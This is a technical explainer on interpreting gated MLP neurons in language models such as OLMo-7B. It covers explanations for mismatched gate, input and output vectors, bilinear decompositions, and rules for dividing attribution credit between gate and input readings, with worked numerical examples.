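Token lists and example texts often suggest that a neuron's three vectors concern different things. In OLMo-7B, for instance, the gate vector of neuron 29.9734 favours place names from the East, the input vector favours men's first names, and the output vector favours the beginnings of foreign names. Such a mismatch has at least six possible explanations, and each leads to a different description of the neuron. Examining the weights usually narrows the choice, but settling it requires checking how the neuron behaves on text. More than one explanation can be true, since the gate and input vectors can both detect the same concept while the output vector writes a related one.

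| Explanation | What the vectors look like | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reading | the lists are incoherent, or change with the sign or the token matrix | reverse the signs, try the other matrix, look at one channel at a time |
| Double checking | gate and input lists share a concept, although the vectors are far apart | both values rise on the same tokens |
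| Condition and content | the gate list suggests a context, the input list a topic that the output serves | with the gate open, the input value takes both signs and the effect follows it |
| Association | gate and input lists agree, and the output list has a related concept | the output vector keeps its meaning without its overlap with the input vector |
| Removal | the output vector points against the input vector | switching the neuron off makes the word more likely |
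| Interaction of three concepts | three coherent lists with little in common | each condition also occurs alone, and alone has little effect |

### Five neurons from OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each of their six classes. The "again" neuron was one of them, and the table below gives the other five. The signs follow the gate-input convention, except for 29.4180, whose cosine is too close to zero.

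| Neuron | Gate vector favours | Input vector favours | Output vector favours | Cosines (gate-input, gate-output, input-output) | Strongest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | *review* | *review* | *review* | 0.53, 0.50, 0.71 | 13.75, on the line break between a book's description and its reviews |
| 28.9766 | *well*, and disfavours *far*, *high* | *well* | *well* | 0.48, 0.41, 0.60 | 18.63, on *Oh* before *, well* |
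| 29.10900 | *today*, *nowadays*, and disfavours *these* | the opposite of *these* | *these* | 0.50, −0.50, −0.58 | 12.79, at the end of a sentence about how social media tools come and go |
| 30.10972 | the opposite of *when* | *timing*, *dates*, and disfavours *when* | *when* | 0.45, −0.58, −0.42 | 6.14, on *at* where *at once* would fit |
| 29.4180 | *here*, *therein*, and disfavours *there*, *we* | *here*, *in* | *there* | −0.03, −0.41, 0.07 | 14.41, on *or* in *here or there* |

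The *review* neuron's three vectors agree, and it strengthens a prediction of *review* that the residual stream already contains. The other four neurons each need at least one of the explanations above.

All five neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze considered only neurons whose output vectors single out a small set of tokens, which leaves 1,729 of the model's 352,256 neurons, or about 0.5%. For most classes, they then took the neuron with the highest kurtosis. Such neurons are concentrated at the end of the model, so all five are in layers 28 to 30 of 32. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that their interpretations are possible, not definitive, and may not apply to less interpretable neurons or to earlier layers. The five are also unusual in their gate-input cosine, which is about 0.5 for four of them but near zero for most of the model's neurons.

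### Ruling out a misleading reading

A reading error can look like any of the other explanations, so it makes sense to rule one out first. The easiest thing to check is the sign. In neuron 30.5372, the gate vector favours *institute* and disfavours *natural*, the input vector favours *wildlife* and disfavours *institute*, and the output vector favours *natural* and disfavours *institute*. On *Massachusetts*, where *Institute* is a likely next word, the gate opens and the input value is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, and this subtraction promotes *Institute*. If the signs of the input and output vectors are both reversed, all three vectors favour *institute* and the mismatch disappears. Someone who read only the top of each original list would miss this and conclude that the neuron combines institutes with wildlife to predict *natural*.

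The choice of token matrix can also create a mismatch. With the embedding matrix, *Ireland* is among the top tokens of all three vectors of neuron 4.6517. With the unembedding matrix, the gate vector is related to Ireland, the input vector's list includes *Irish* and *Dublin* among many other tokens, and the output vector disfavours *UK* and *London*, which could suggest a more complicated reading about Irish independence. The simpler reading from the embedding matrix seems more likely because the neuron is in layer 4, where the residual stream still contains much of the current token's embedding.

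Sometimes no token matrix will help, because the neuron affects the output through later layers. Oh and colleagues classified every neuron in their 405-million-parameter ungated models by its effect on the tokens that activate it. Only one in twelve moved the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten had little effect on the scores, but neurons in later layers read what they wrote. These contributions faded slowly, with about three fifths of what the residual stream would be expected to carry forward remaining after four layers and a fifth after twelve. The proportions may differ in large gated models, but an odd output list in a middle layer is weak evidence that the neuron does something odd.

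Finally, a vector may mix several concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, lists this among the main obstacles to reading a network's weights like a computer program, because a neuron's role depends on the context. The gate list might then show the neuron's role in one kind of text and the output list its role in another. For example, Avrahamy and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both *negative* and *until*. Taking a single theme from each vector would make it look like a puzzling combination of the two.

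To test for mixing, a researcher can split the vectors into vocabulary channels and sort the strongest example texts by the gate channel that best matches the stream. If the three vectors agree within each group of texts, the mismatch came from pooling the groups. Removing one channel from the gate vector should then silence the neuron on one group and leave the others almost unchanged. A true interaction has no such division, because every strong example needs both readings. The choice of splitting method matters, since the channels from FastICA, a standard algorithm for independent component analysis, scored at or below chance when Avrahamy and colleagues tried it on Gemma's weights.

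### Double checking

The *well* neuron's gate and input vectors both favour *well*, although they are 62 degrees apart. This use of two quite different vectors to test for one concept is called double checking.

A neuron's gate and input vectors can test for the same concept even when they are perpendicular. For example, the gate vector (1, 0) and the input vector (0, 1) each have a dot product of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the unit concept direction (1, 1)/√2. More generally, if two vectors meet at an angle θ, the direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of cos(θ/2) with each.

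Any two vectors have a halfway direction unless they are exactly opposite, so finding one doesn't show that a neuron double-checks. The halfway direction also has to represent something, and one sign that it does is an overlap between the two token lists. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two random lists of 50 would share 50 × 50 / 50,000 = 0.05 tokens on average, so even a few shared tokens are notable. Spelling variants such as *well* and *Well* should count as one token, because their vectors tend to be similar.

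The benefit of a second test is that fewer inputs pass both. Only the part of the stream vector that lies in the plane of the two reading vectors affects their dot products. Suppose its direction is equally likely to be anywhere on a circle in that plane. Each reading is positive on half the circle. The two half-circles are offset by θ, so they overlap on an arc of π − θ out of 2π, and the share of inputs that make both readings positive is

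(π − θ) / 2π

This is one half when the vectors point the same way and one quarter when they are perpendicular. The drawback of the second test is that each vector reads the concept less strongly. The last column gives the product of the two readings when all three vectors have length 1 and the stream points halfway.

| Angle between gate and input | Cosine of each with the halfway direction | Share of inputs with both readings positive | Product of the readings |
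|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 17% | 0.25 |

Longer weight vectors can offset the weaker product, so the narrower test need not weaken the response. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this precision may be why conditional enrichment and depletion are so much more common than their unconditional forms. This is reasonable, but it assumes that most neurons with perpendicular reading vectors test for one concept, and a handful of selected cases isn't enough to show this.

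The *there* neuron is the purest example of the five. Its gate and input vectors are almost exactly perpendicular, yet both favour *here*. Gerstner and Schütze interpret them as reading different aspects of the same prediction, that the next word will refer to a place.

The gate and input tests can also disagree, and then a gated neuron doesn't behave like an ordinary AND. Neuron 25.8607 activates on *Paris*. All three of its vectors favour words related to cities, and its output vector disfavours other kinds of place, such as villages and national governments. If the gate opens but the input value is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector and so promotes the other readings, which would suit a sentence where *Paris* means the French government.

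### Cosines between weights and correlations on text

The shares in the table are illustrations, because they assume that stream vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and real ones are not. Double checking depends on whether the gate value and the input value rise and fall together on text, and the angle between the weights doesn't determine that.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the normalised stream, which records how much it varies in each direction. The correlation between the two values is

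(w_gate · Σ w_in) / √((w_gate · Σ w_gate) × (w_in · Σ w_in))

If the stream varies equally in all directions, Σ cancels and the correlation is the cosine. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Take the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, and suppose the stream has a variance of 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). The correlation is then 0.8, although the cosine is 0. For normally distributed values with a mean of zero, the sign formula applied earlier to the "again" neuron holds with the correlation in place of the cosine. The probability of a shared sign is

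1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.80

Both values are positive on about 40% of inputs, instead of the 25% that the angle between the weights would suggest. The second test therefore excludes only about 20% of the inputs that pass the first, instead of 50%. In this example, the inputs' standard deviation is only three times as large in one direction as in the other.

The average gate and input values also matter, because they affect the signs of the two values but not the correlation between them. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes a roughly constant component in the residual stream of Phi-2, an ungated model. This component's dot product with a neuron's reading vector is about the same on most tokens, so it works like a threshold that the rest of the stream has to overcome. In a gated neuron, a constant component could push the gate value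 up and the input value down.

In a simple model of constant offsets, the gate and input values have a correlation of 0.72, the gate-input cosine of the "again" neuron. The gate value averages one standard deviation above zero, and the input value averages one below. The gate value is then positive and the input value negative on 68% of tokens, while both are negative on 16% and both positive on 16%. Gerstner and Schütze measured 67.7% for the first combination and 17.34% for both negative. Because the two averages were chosen freely and could be adjusted to fit many results, this match shows only that constant offsets are a possible explanation.

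It is therefore better to measure the correlation on text than to infer it from weights. This requires storing only running totals of the two values, their squares and their product, not individual activations. But a correlation over all tokens can miss double checking of a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a thousand and raises both values by five standard deviations, while on other tokens they vary independently. The overall correlation is then only 0.02.

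The researcher can solve this with a second measurement, the average input value on tokens where the gate value is very high. In the same example, about 42% of the tokens with a gate value more than three standard deviations above its usual level contain the concept. Across all of these high-gate tokens, the input value averages 2.1 standard deviations above its own usual level. If the neuron were not double checking, that average would be no higher than usual. The researcher should also run the measurement in reverse, selecting tokens by input value, because one vector may respond to the concept more broadly than the other.

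Artificial text can distort these measurements. In Phi-2, an input that repeats one token inflates the number that normalisation divides the residual stream by, and the constant component falls from about 7 to about 1. This shifts a neuron's effective threshold, so the neuron may respond to such a prompt in a way it never does to ordinary text.

### A condition in the gate, content in the input

The *when* neuron's gate opens if the stream contains the opposite of *when*, meaning that the model does not yet predict the word. The neuron's input value grows with the presence of time-related words such as *timing* and *dates*, so when the gate is open, the neuron promotes *when* in proportion to how much the context is about time. If neither *when* nor time-related words are present, the input value is negative and the neuron suppresses *when* further.

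This differs from double checking in how it treats negative readings. When both readings are large and positive, it hardly matters which vector is the gate. Gate and input values of 4 and 3 give an activation of 11.8, and swapping them gives 11.4. With values of 4 and −3, the activation is −11.8, but swapping them gives −0.6, because the negative reading now closes the gate. It therefore matters which vector is the gate only for a neuron whose input value is often negative while the gate is open.

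The five case neurons fit this distinction fairly well. In the *review*, *well*, *these* and *there* neurons, the largest positive activation is five to six times the size of the largest negative one. In the *when* neuron, it is 2.3 times the size. This comparison is only suggestive, because it uses single extreme tokens from five neurons. A better check is to plot the input value for all tokens with an open gate. With double checking, the tokens with the highest gate values should have mostly positive input values. With a condition and separate content, the input values should fall on both sides of zero, with different kinds of text on each side.

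The explanations can overlap even here. The *when* neuron's input vector also disfavours *when*, and its cosine with the gate vector is 0.45, so both vectors partly test for the absence of *when*. Neuron 31.2135 may be a cleaner example. Its gate vector favours single letters and symbols over English words, while its input and output vectors mostly favour Chinese or Japanese characters. Gerstner and Schütze tentatively read it as choosing the right character set once the text is no longer English, based on a quick look at the weights without the check described above.

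### Association: reading one thing and writing another

In a neuron that reads *Ireland* and writes *Dublin*, the gate and input vectors agree, but the output vector differs from both. The *there* and *these* neurons belong in this category as well as under double checking. The *there* neuron reads *here* and writes *there*, as in *here or there*. The gate vector of the *these* neuron favours *today* and *nowadays*, and *these* begins the phrase *these days*, which means much the same.

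The input-output cosine is a poor guide to association. Related words often have similar vectors, so an output vector for *Dublin* may overlap with an input vector for *Ireland* even if the neuron's function is to add the capital. The reverse also happens, as with the *there* neuron, whose input-output cosine is only 0.07.

One way to separate an association from plain strengthening is to remove the overlap and read what is left. Scale the input vector to length 1 and subtract from w_out its component along it:

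w_out − (w_out · w_in) × w_in

If the remainder still promotes *Dublin* and other Irish cities, the neuron writes something that its input vector did not read. If the remainder has no clear theme, the neuron mostly strengthens what was already there.

The example texts provide a further check on whether an association is useful. In the strongest examples for the *there* neuron, *there* should often be the actual next word or a plausible one. If the associated word never fits, it is worth going back to the checks for a misleading reading, especially in early layers.

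### Removal of what the neuron read

When a neuron's output vector points against its input vector, what the neuron removes depends on what a positive input value means. The *these* neuron is a conditional depletion neuron by its cosines, but its input vector points away from *these*. Its input value is therefore positive when *these* is missing from the stream, and the neuron then adds *these*. Strictly, it does weaken what it detects, which is the absence of *these*, but describing it as a neuron that removes *these* would get its main effect backwards. The same is true of the *when* neuron. Among the case neurons, the "again" neuron comes closest to ordinary removal, since it most often suppresses *again*.

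A neuron can also combine removal and association, suppressing one word while promoting related ones. Both reading vectors of neuron 29.4101 favour *YouTube*, but its output vector ranks *YouTube* almost last and promotes *views*, *channels* and words beginning with *subscrib*. The neuron activates on *YouTube*, where the next word is more likely to be *channels* than another *YouTube*.

A neuron whose gate value is usually slightly negative can, on average, weaken what its weights suggest it strengthens. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, Oh and colleagues found this disagreement between weights and average response in nearly every neuron. The disagreement grew during training. In the early layers, the two measures agreed on the sign for 80% of neurons after 4 billion tokens and for 17% at the end, while the share of neurons whose gate factor is negative on average rose from 18% to 84%. When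 Oh and colleagues excluded the neurons' inputs at tokens with a negative gate value, agreement rose to 90–92% in every gated model they tested.

Those tokens may still matter, because *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* finds that the grammatical role of negative gate values is strongest in early layers. A researcher who suspects removal should therefore test for it separately when the gate is open and when it is slightly closed.

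The most direct test is to switch the neuron off on texts where the stream already favours the word. The word's probability should rise if the neuron removes the word, and fall if the neuron adds a missing word, as the *these* neuron does. If the effect on the next token is too small to see, as it may be in earlier layers, comparing the input reading just before and just after the neuron writes is a better test.

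### An interaction of three concepts

Some neurons may combine two unrelated conditions into a third thing, and neuron 29.9734 is a candidate. Its gate vector favours names such as *Iran* and *Ukraine*, its input vector favours men's first names, and its output vector favours word pieces that could begin a foreign name. The neuron activates on *Muhammad*, which fits both conditions, and a foreign surname could well follow. Neuron 30.3143 is less convincing. Its gate vector favours authorities such as officials and researchers, its input vector disfavours words of uncertainty such as *reportedly* and *allegedly*, and its output vector disfavours *police* and *court*. A negative activation would then promote *police* where a text reports an allegation. This interpretation fits all three vectors, but that isn't enough to establish it, because the neuron activates on *Philippines* and Gerstner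 and Schütze could not say why.

The natural test uses texts with both conditions, only the first, only the second, and neither. Suppose the first condition raises the gate value from −3 to 2 and the second raises the input value from 0.5 to 4. The activations would be as follows.

| | Second condition absent | Second condition present |
|---|---|---|
| First condition absent | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| First condition present | 0.88 | 7.05 |

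If the two effects added up, the activation with both present would be 0.38. The excess shows an interaction, but this alone is weak evidence about which concepts the vectors detect, because every gated neuron multiplies its gate and input values. The useful evidence comes from the other cells, which require texts with an Eastern place but no first name, and texts with an English first name but no link to the East. If the gate value responds only in the first set and the input value only in the second, the two vectors detect different things. If both values rise in both sets, the two vectors detect the same broader concept, perhaps names in general.

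An interaction can also be hard to see in a list of the strongest activations. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) examines small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Neurons in this task tend to rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers increase, and the paper measures how much each neuron concentrates on particular frequencies. In one gated model, this concentration averaged 0.360 for gate values, 0.371 for input values and 0.220 for their products. Simple classifiers could still recover the answer perfectly from any of the three, so the multiplication spread the information out without destroying it.

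A standard identity may explain the drop:

cos(px) × cos(qx) = ½ cos((p + q)x) + ½ cos((p − q)x)

Multiplying two waves of different frequencies gives two new waves, at the sum and the difference of the original frequencies, so the product is more complicated than either factor. The same thing could happen with words, although language has no such regular frequencies and this result comes from a single training run on a toy task. A neuron's activation might look like noise while its gate value and input value each follow a clear rule. Ranking example texts separately by gate value and by input value would reveal this, and GLUScope's data already include both rankings. For a suspected interaction, those rankings are a better place to start than the strongest activations.

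## Dividing credit between the gate and the input

A gated neuron multiplies two readings, so neither reading vector produces an activation alone. With a gate value of 2 and an input value of 3, the activation is 5.28, and asking how much of it comes from the gate vector is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Yet researchers often trace a model's output backwards, layer by layer, to find what caused it, and at each gated neuron they have to divide the credit between what the gate vector read and what the input vector read. An equal division seems reasonable if the two vectors have the same role in the product, which is nearly true only when the gate value is large and positive.

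### Two parts of one activation

The sigmoid σ(g) equals ½ + ½ tanh(g/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With g for the gate value and i for the input value, this gives an exact split of the activation:

Swish(g) × i = gi/2 + (gi/2) × tanh(g/2)

The first part is a plain product, in which gate and input are interchangeable. In the second part, g × tanh(g/2) has the same value for g and −g, so the sign of the result depends only on the sign of the input value. The two parts therefore have the same sign when the gate value is positive and partly cancel when it is negative.

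| Gate value | Input value | First part | Second part | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.28 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.72 | 5.72 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −2.28 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −3 | 2.28 | −0.72 |
| −6 | 3 | −9 | 8.96 | −0.04 |

Swapping the two readings changes only the second part, as the first two rows show. At a gate value of −6, the two parts almost cancel, so the gate is nearly closed. At large positive gate values, they are almost equal, so the activation is close to gi. GELU splits in the same way, with a different S-shaped function in place of tanh.

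The two parts can also be measured separately. Negating the stream vector x negates both readings, which leaves the first part unchanged and flips the sign of the second. Averaging the responses to x and −x therefore gives the first part, and half their difference gives the second. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) uses this to recover a feed-forward layer's weights from its responses to chosen inputs.

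### The product as a difference of squares

The plain product can also be written with two squares:

gi = ¼(g + i)² − ¼(g − i)²

The sum g + i is the dot product of the stream with w_gate + w_in, and the difference g − i is its dot product with w_gate − w_in. The product gi equals (g + i)²/4 − (g − i)²/4. If g and i are both 2, these terms are 4 and 0, so the product is 4. If g is 4 and i is 0, the sum is the same, but both terms are 4 and the product is 0. For a given sum, the subtracted term makes the product smaller the more g and i differ, which is why the product behaves like an AND.

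The angle between the reading vectors determines how large each square can get. If we rescale w_in to the length of w_gate and adjust w_out to compensate, the sum and difference vectors are perpendicular. For a stream vector of fixed length, the maximum values of the two squares are then in the ratio 1 + c to 1 − c, where c is the cosine between w_gate and w_in. When c is 1, the second square vanishes and the neuron has a single detector. When c is 0.5, the first square's maximum is three times the second's. When c is 0, which is close to the typical value in trained models, the maximums are equal and no single direction can replace the pair.

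Squaring a number removes its sign, so a plain product gives the same output for a stream vector and its opposite. The Swish function largely removes this symmetry. The table shows a neuron whose reading vectors are perpendicular and equal in length.

| Direction of the stream | Gate value | Input value | Plain product | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_gate + w_in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.52 |
| the opposite of w_gate + w_in | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0.48 |
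| w_gate − w_in | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3.52 |
| the opposite of w_gate − w_in | −2 | 2 | −4 | −0.48 |

Such a neuron is roughly two one-sided detectors that share an output vector, one adding it to the stream and the other subtracting it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the activation fastest. When the gate is open and the gate and input values have similar magnitudes, the gradient points along w_in + w_gate if the input value is positive and along w_in − w_gate if it is negative.

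Treating the two reading vectors as one detector therefore makes sense within a single pole, for example when a neuron double-checks one concept, but not across both poles. It also fails within a pole if the two readings vary independently, because you then can't tell from the halfway direction which of them changed.

### Layers without the nonlinearity

In a bilinear layer, the difference of squares describes each neuron exactly. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed these layers as easier to study. If the stream is the sum of two features, multiplying out the gate and input readings gives four terms, one for each feature with itself and two for the features with each other. However many features there are, each term involves at most two of them, so a researcher can study the pairs one at a time and add up the results. This doesn't work in a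 ReLU layer, because whether a neuron is on depends on all the features at once.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues turned this into a practical method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They choose a direction u in the layer's output, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The layer's total output along u is

sum over neurons of (w_out · u) × (w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) = xᵀQx

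where the matrix Q is the sum of (w_out · u) × w_gate w_inᵀ over all neurons. Because x appears on both sides of Q, only the symmetric part of the matrix matters. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and in terms of these the output is

λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

There are no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes independently. For a single neuron, at most two eigenvalues are nonzero, and the formula reduces to the difference of squares. A whole layer could have as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, so the method helps only if a few of them are much larger than the rest.

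In a small classifier of handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 looked like pen strokes, such as its horizontal top bar in two different positions. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The clearest example from language is a feature that activates on words like *not* and promotes words like *good*. Pearce and colleagues found this not-good feature with a sparse autoencoder in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. Its matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A negative-sentiment feature has about the same dot product with both eigenvectors, so its two contributions cancel when it appears alone. If a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates and the not-good feature activates. This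 is the AND from the difference of squares, but computed across a whole layer. Where the not-good feature is active, the two eigenvectors alone predict its activation with a correlation of 0.66.

This example was hand-picked, but the pattern is more general. In two larger bilinear models trained on web text, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features. The result depends on the autoencoder, though. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed.

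### What carries over to SwiGLU

In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron's term in Q has an extra factor of σ(g), which differs from token to token, so there is no fixed matrix to decompose. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about the whole layer. The gate, input and output matrices can be stacked into one array, but the array doesn't correspond to any operation the model performs. A researcher could hold every σ(g) at its value on one token and calculate eigenvectors, but those eigenvectors would describe only that token.

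The approximation works best where gates are wide open and σ(g) is near 1. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) applies a matrix like Q to Llama 2 7B to explain "massive activations", the extremely large values that a few entries of the stream take at certain tokens. For those entries, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so the layer strongly amplifies a single direction. Most tokens have almost no component in that direction. The method suits this extreme case, but the result provides little information about ordinary neurons with half-open gates.

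Another option is to change the model. The Swish function has a more general form, g × σ(βg), and common models use β = 1. With this form, the split becomes

gi/2 + (gi/2) × tanh(βg/2)

so lowering β to 0 removes the second part and leaves a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues did this gradually to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training, followed by another 280 million tokens at β = 0. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training with the normal Swish. A model can therefore learn to do without most of what the second part provides. This isn't evidence that the original neurons were working as plain products, because the weights changed during the conversion.

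A bilinear model trained from scratch also performs nearly as well as a SwiGLU model. In a six-layer test, its loss was 1.337 against 1.321 for SwiGLU with the same data, and 1.337 against 1.336 with the same training time. More recent work, such as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), fits bilinear functions to the representations of existing language models, so the language model itself does not need to be bilinear.

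### Counting the same activation twice

The standard way to assign credit is to multiply each quantity by its gradient, which is how much the output would change per unit change in that quantity. For a gated neuron, the two amounts are

- gate: g × Swish′(g) × i
- input: i × Swish(g)

At a gate value of 2 and an input value of 3, the slope Swish′(2) is 1.09, so the credit is 6.54 for the gate and 5.28 for the input. The total is 11.8, more than twice the activation of 5.28.

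Most of the excess comes from the multiplication. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, because setting either one to zero would remove all of it. The rest comes from the curve of the Swish function, which can also give the gate too little credit. At a gate value of −1.28, where Swish reaches its minimum, the slope is zero, so the gate gets no credit even though its negative value reverses the sign of the product.

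The doubling matters because it affects paths unequally. Arora and colleagues show that every gated layer on a path doubles the credit again, so a path through three of them looks eight times as important as it should relative to a path through none. They hold σ(g) constant, so doubling the stream vector multiplies the activation by four. For any function that grows with the square of its input, gradient times input sums to exactly twice the function's value.

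Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, fixes both problems with two rules. The identity rule replaces Swish(g) with g × σ(g) and treats σ(g) as a constant, so the curve no longer affects the gradient. The half rule then replaces a product with

½ × product + ½ × (the same product, treated as a constant)

The value stays the same, but the gradient is half as large. Arora and colleagues apply exactly this combination to each neuron of the gated layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and their finding that small sets of neurons can account for a behaviour relies on it. If a component p of the stream comes from one earlier source, its share of the activation is

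½ × σ(g) × [i × (w_gate · p) + g × (w_in · p)]

and the shares of all the components add up to the activation.

For example, suppose the stream has two components, A and B. A contributes 2 to the gate value and 1 to the input value, while B contributes nothing to the gate value and 2 to the input value. The gate and input values are again 2 and 3. The half rule gives A a share of 3.52 and B a share of 1.76. Removing A would reduce the activation from 5.28 to zero, and removing B would lower it by 3.52, so the two effects add up to more than the activation. In a plain product, the half rule gives the same shares as adding the components in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. This justifies the rule better than the fact that its shares sum to the activation, which is also true of many other rules.

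Some of those rules come from work on LSTMs. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes one that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies this rule on the grounds that LSTM gates are not meant to be information themselves. It also compares proportional and equal divisions of the credit. The table applies several rules to the same activation. The totals differ slightly because of rounding.

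| Rule | Gate | Input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Gradient times input, σ(g) held constant | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| RelP: σ(g) held constant, half rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated gradients: gradient averaged while both readings grow from zero | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| All credit to the signal | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Proportional to the two factors, 1.76 and 3 | 1.96 | 3.33 | 5.28 |

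The proportional rule is a poor choice for gated neurons because it depends on the arbitrary length of w_in. Doubling w_in and halving w_out would raise the input's share from 63% to 77%.

The main evidence for RelP is a comparison of its estimates with activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measure the effect. The test prompts mention two people and end just before the name of the one who receives something. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the plain gradient. But GPT-2 has no gated layers, so the half rule was not used. RelP also did better in Qwen2 and Gemma-2-2B, which are gated, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the half rule from that of RelP's other changes. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads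 and layers in Llama-3.1, Arora and colleagues found the same average error, 0.08, for RelP and the best plain-gradient method.

No rule of this kind shows which of the two readings mattered more. The half rule always credits them equally. A researcher can instead compare two texts. If the gate and input readings are 2 and 3 in one text and 4 and 6 in another, the activation rises from 5.28 to 23.57, a factor of 4.5. The gate factor grows 2.2 times and the input value doubles, so the gate contributes slightly more of the increase. These ratios do not depend on the arbitrary lengths of w_in and w_out.

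### The gate as more than a switch

The gate deserves some credit for a neuron's activation because it affects the activation's size as well as switching the neuron on and off. Swish has no upper limit, so doubling both the gate and input readings of an open neuron roughly quadruples its activation. *PowLU* (2026) treats this growth as a defect, because the resulting outliers can make training unstable, especially at low numerical precision, and proposes a different function.

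Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested how much trained models depend on large gate values. They trained SwiGLU models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, then changed the gate function in three ways for gate values above 0.88, without retraining. The first change held the gate factor at 0.62, its value at 0.88, the second made it decay smoothly, and the third set it to zero.

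| Change above a gate value of 0.88 | Increase in loss, 9M model | Increase in loss, 30M model |
|---|---|---|
| Gate factor held at 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Gate factor decays | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Gate factor set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

The first change is the most informative here because the gate stays open on the same tokens and only its strength changes. The increase of 0.122 corresponds to about 13% higher perplexity, so the model uses information in the gate's strength. But setting the factor to zero did about eight times as much damage in the 30M model, so whether the gate is open matters much more than how far it is open. Some of the damage from the first change may also occur because holding the factor at 0.62 shrinks the layer's output, which later layers were not trained to handle. Replacing each neuron's large gate factors with their average would be a fairer test.

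Large gate values are rare but account for much of the layer's activity. In the 30M model, the 5% of gate values above 0.88 produced 55% of the total squared activation.

Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with MemGLU, whose gate function, proportional to tanh(g)/cosh(g), peaks at 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. The final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. They conclude that models adapt to whichever gate function they train with, and that unlimited gate values are not necessary at these sizes. MemGLU still passes on graded values, and its negative gate values have as much effect as its positive ones, so the result does not show that a simple switch would be enough. It is unknown whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger.

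For trained SwiGLU models, the results are a good reason to give the gate some of the credit. They also mean that a neuron's description should cover what makes the gate value large, as well as what makes it positive.

### Separating the gate from the neurons

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a layer in which a separate gating network scores a very large pool of neurons for each token and selects the eight with the highest scores. Each selected neuron multiplies its input value by its score, called the gating weight, and by its output vector. The neurons have no Swish or other nonlinear function. Adding one worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 in a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

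Once the gating weights are fixed, the layer is linear, so the contributions of different parts of the stream add up exactly and no rule for sharing credit is needed. Researchers can study the selection separately by transplanting gating weights from one text to another. Schug did this in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, with prompts such as "The turtle was", where the expected word is *slow*. Using the gating weights from a prompt about a different noun moved the prediction only moderately towards that noun's adjective. The effect was stronger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun.

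In tests matched for arithmetic operations, language models with this layer did about as well as or better than those with SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers. The tests didn't account for running time, and current hardware is much better suited to dense layers. The design also doesn't completely solve the problem of shared credit. The gating weights depend on the stream too, so a selected neuron's activation is still a product of two readings, and tracing credit back through the gating network as well requires dividing it between them.

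## Writing and testing one description of the neuron

A complete description of a gated neuron covers when it activates and what it then writes to the residual stream. It can take the form "when the context is X and Y is present, the neuron adds or removes Z", where X comes from the gate vector, Y from the input vector and Z from the output vector. The activation can be positive or negative when the gate is open, so the description needs a clause for each sign.

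| Pole | With the gate open, the stream contains | The neuron promotes | The neuron suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | what the input vector favours | the top of the output vector's token list | the bottom of that list |
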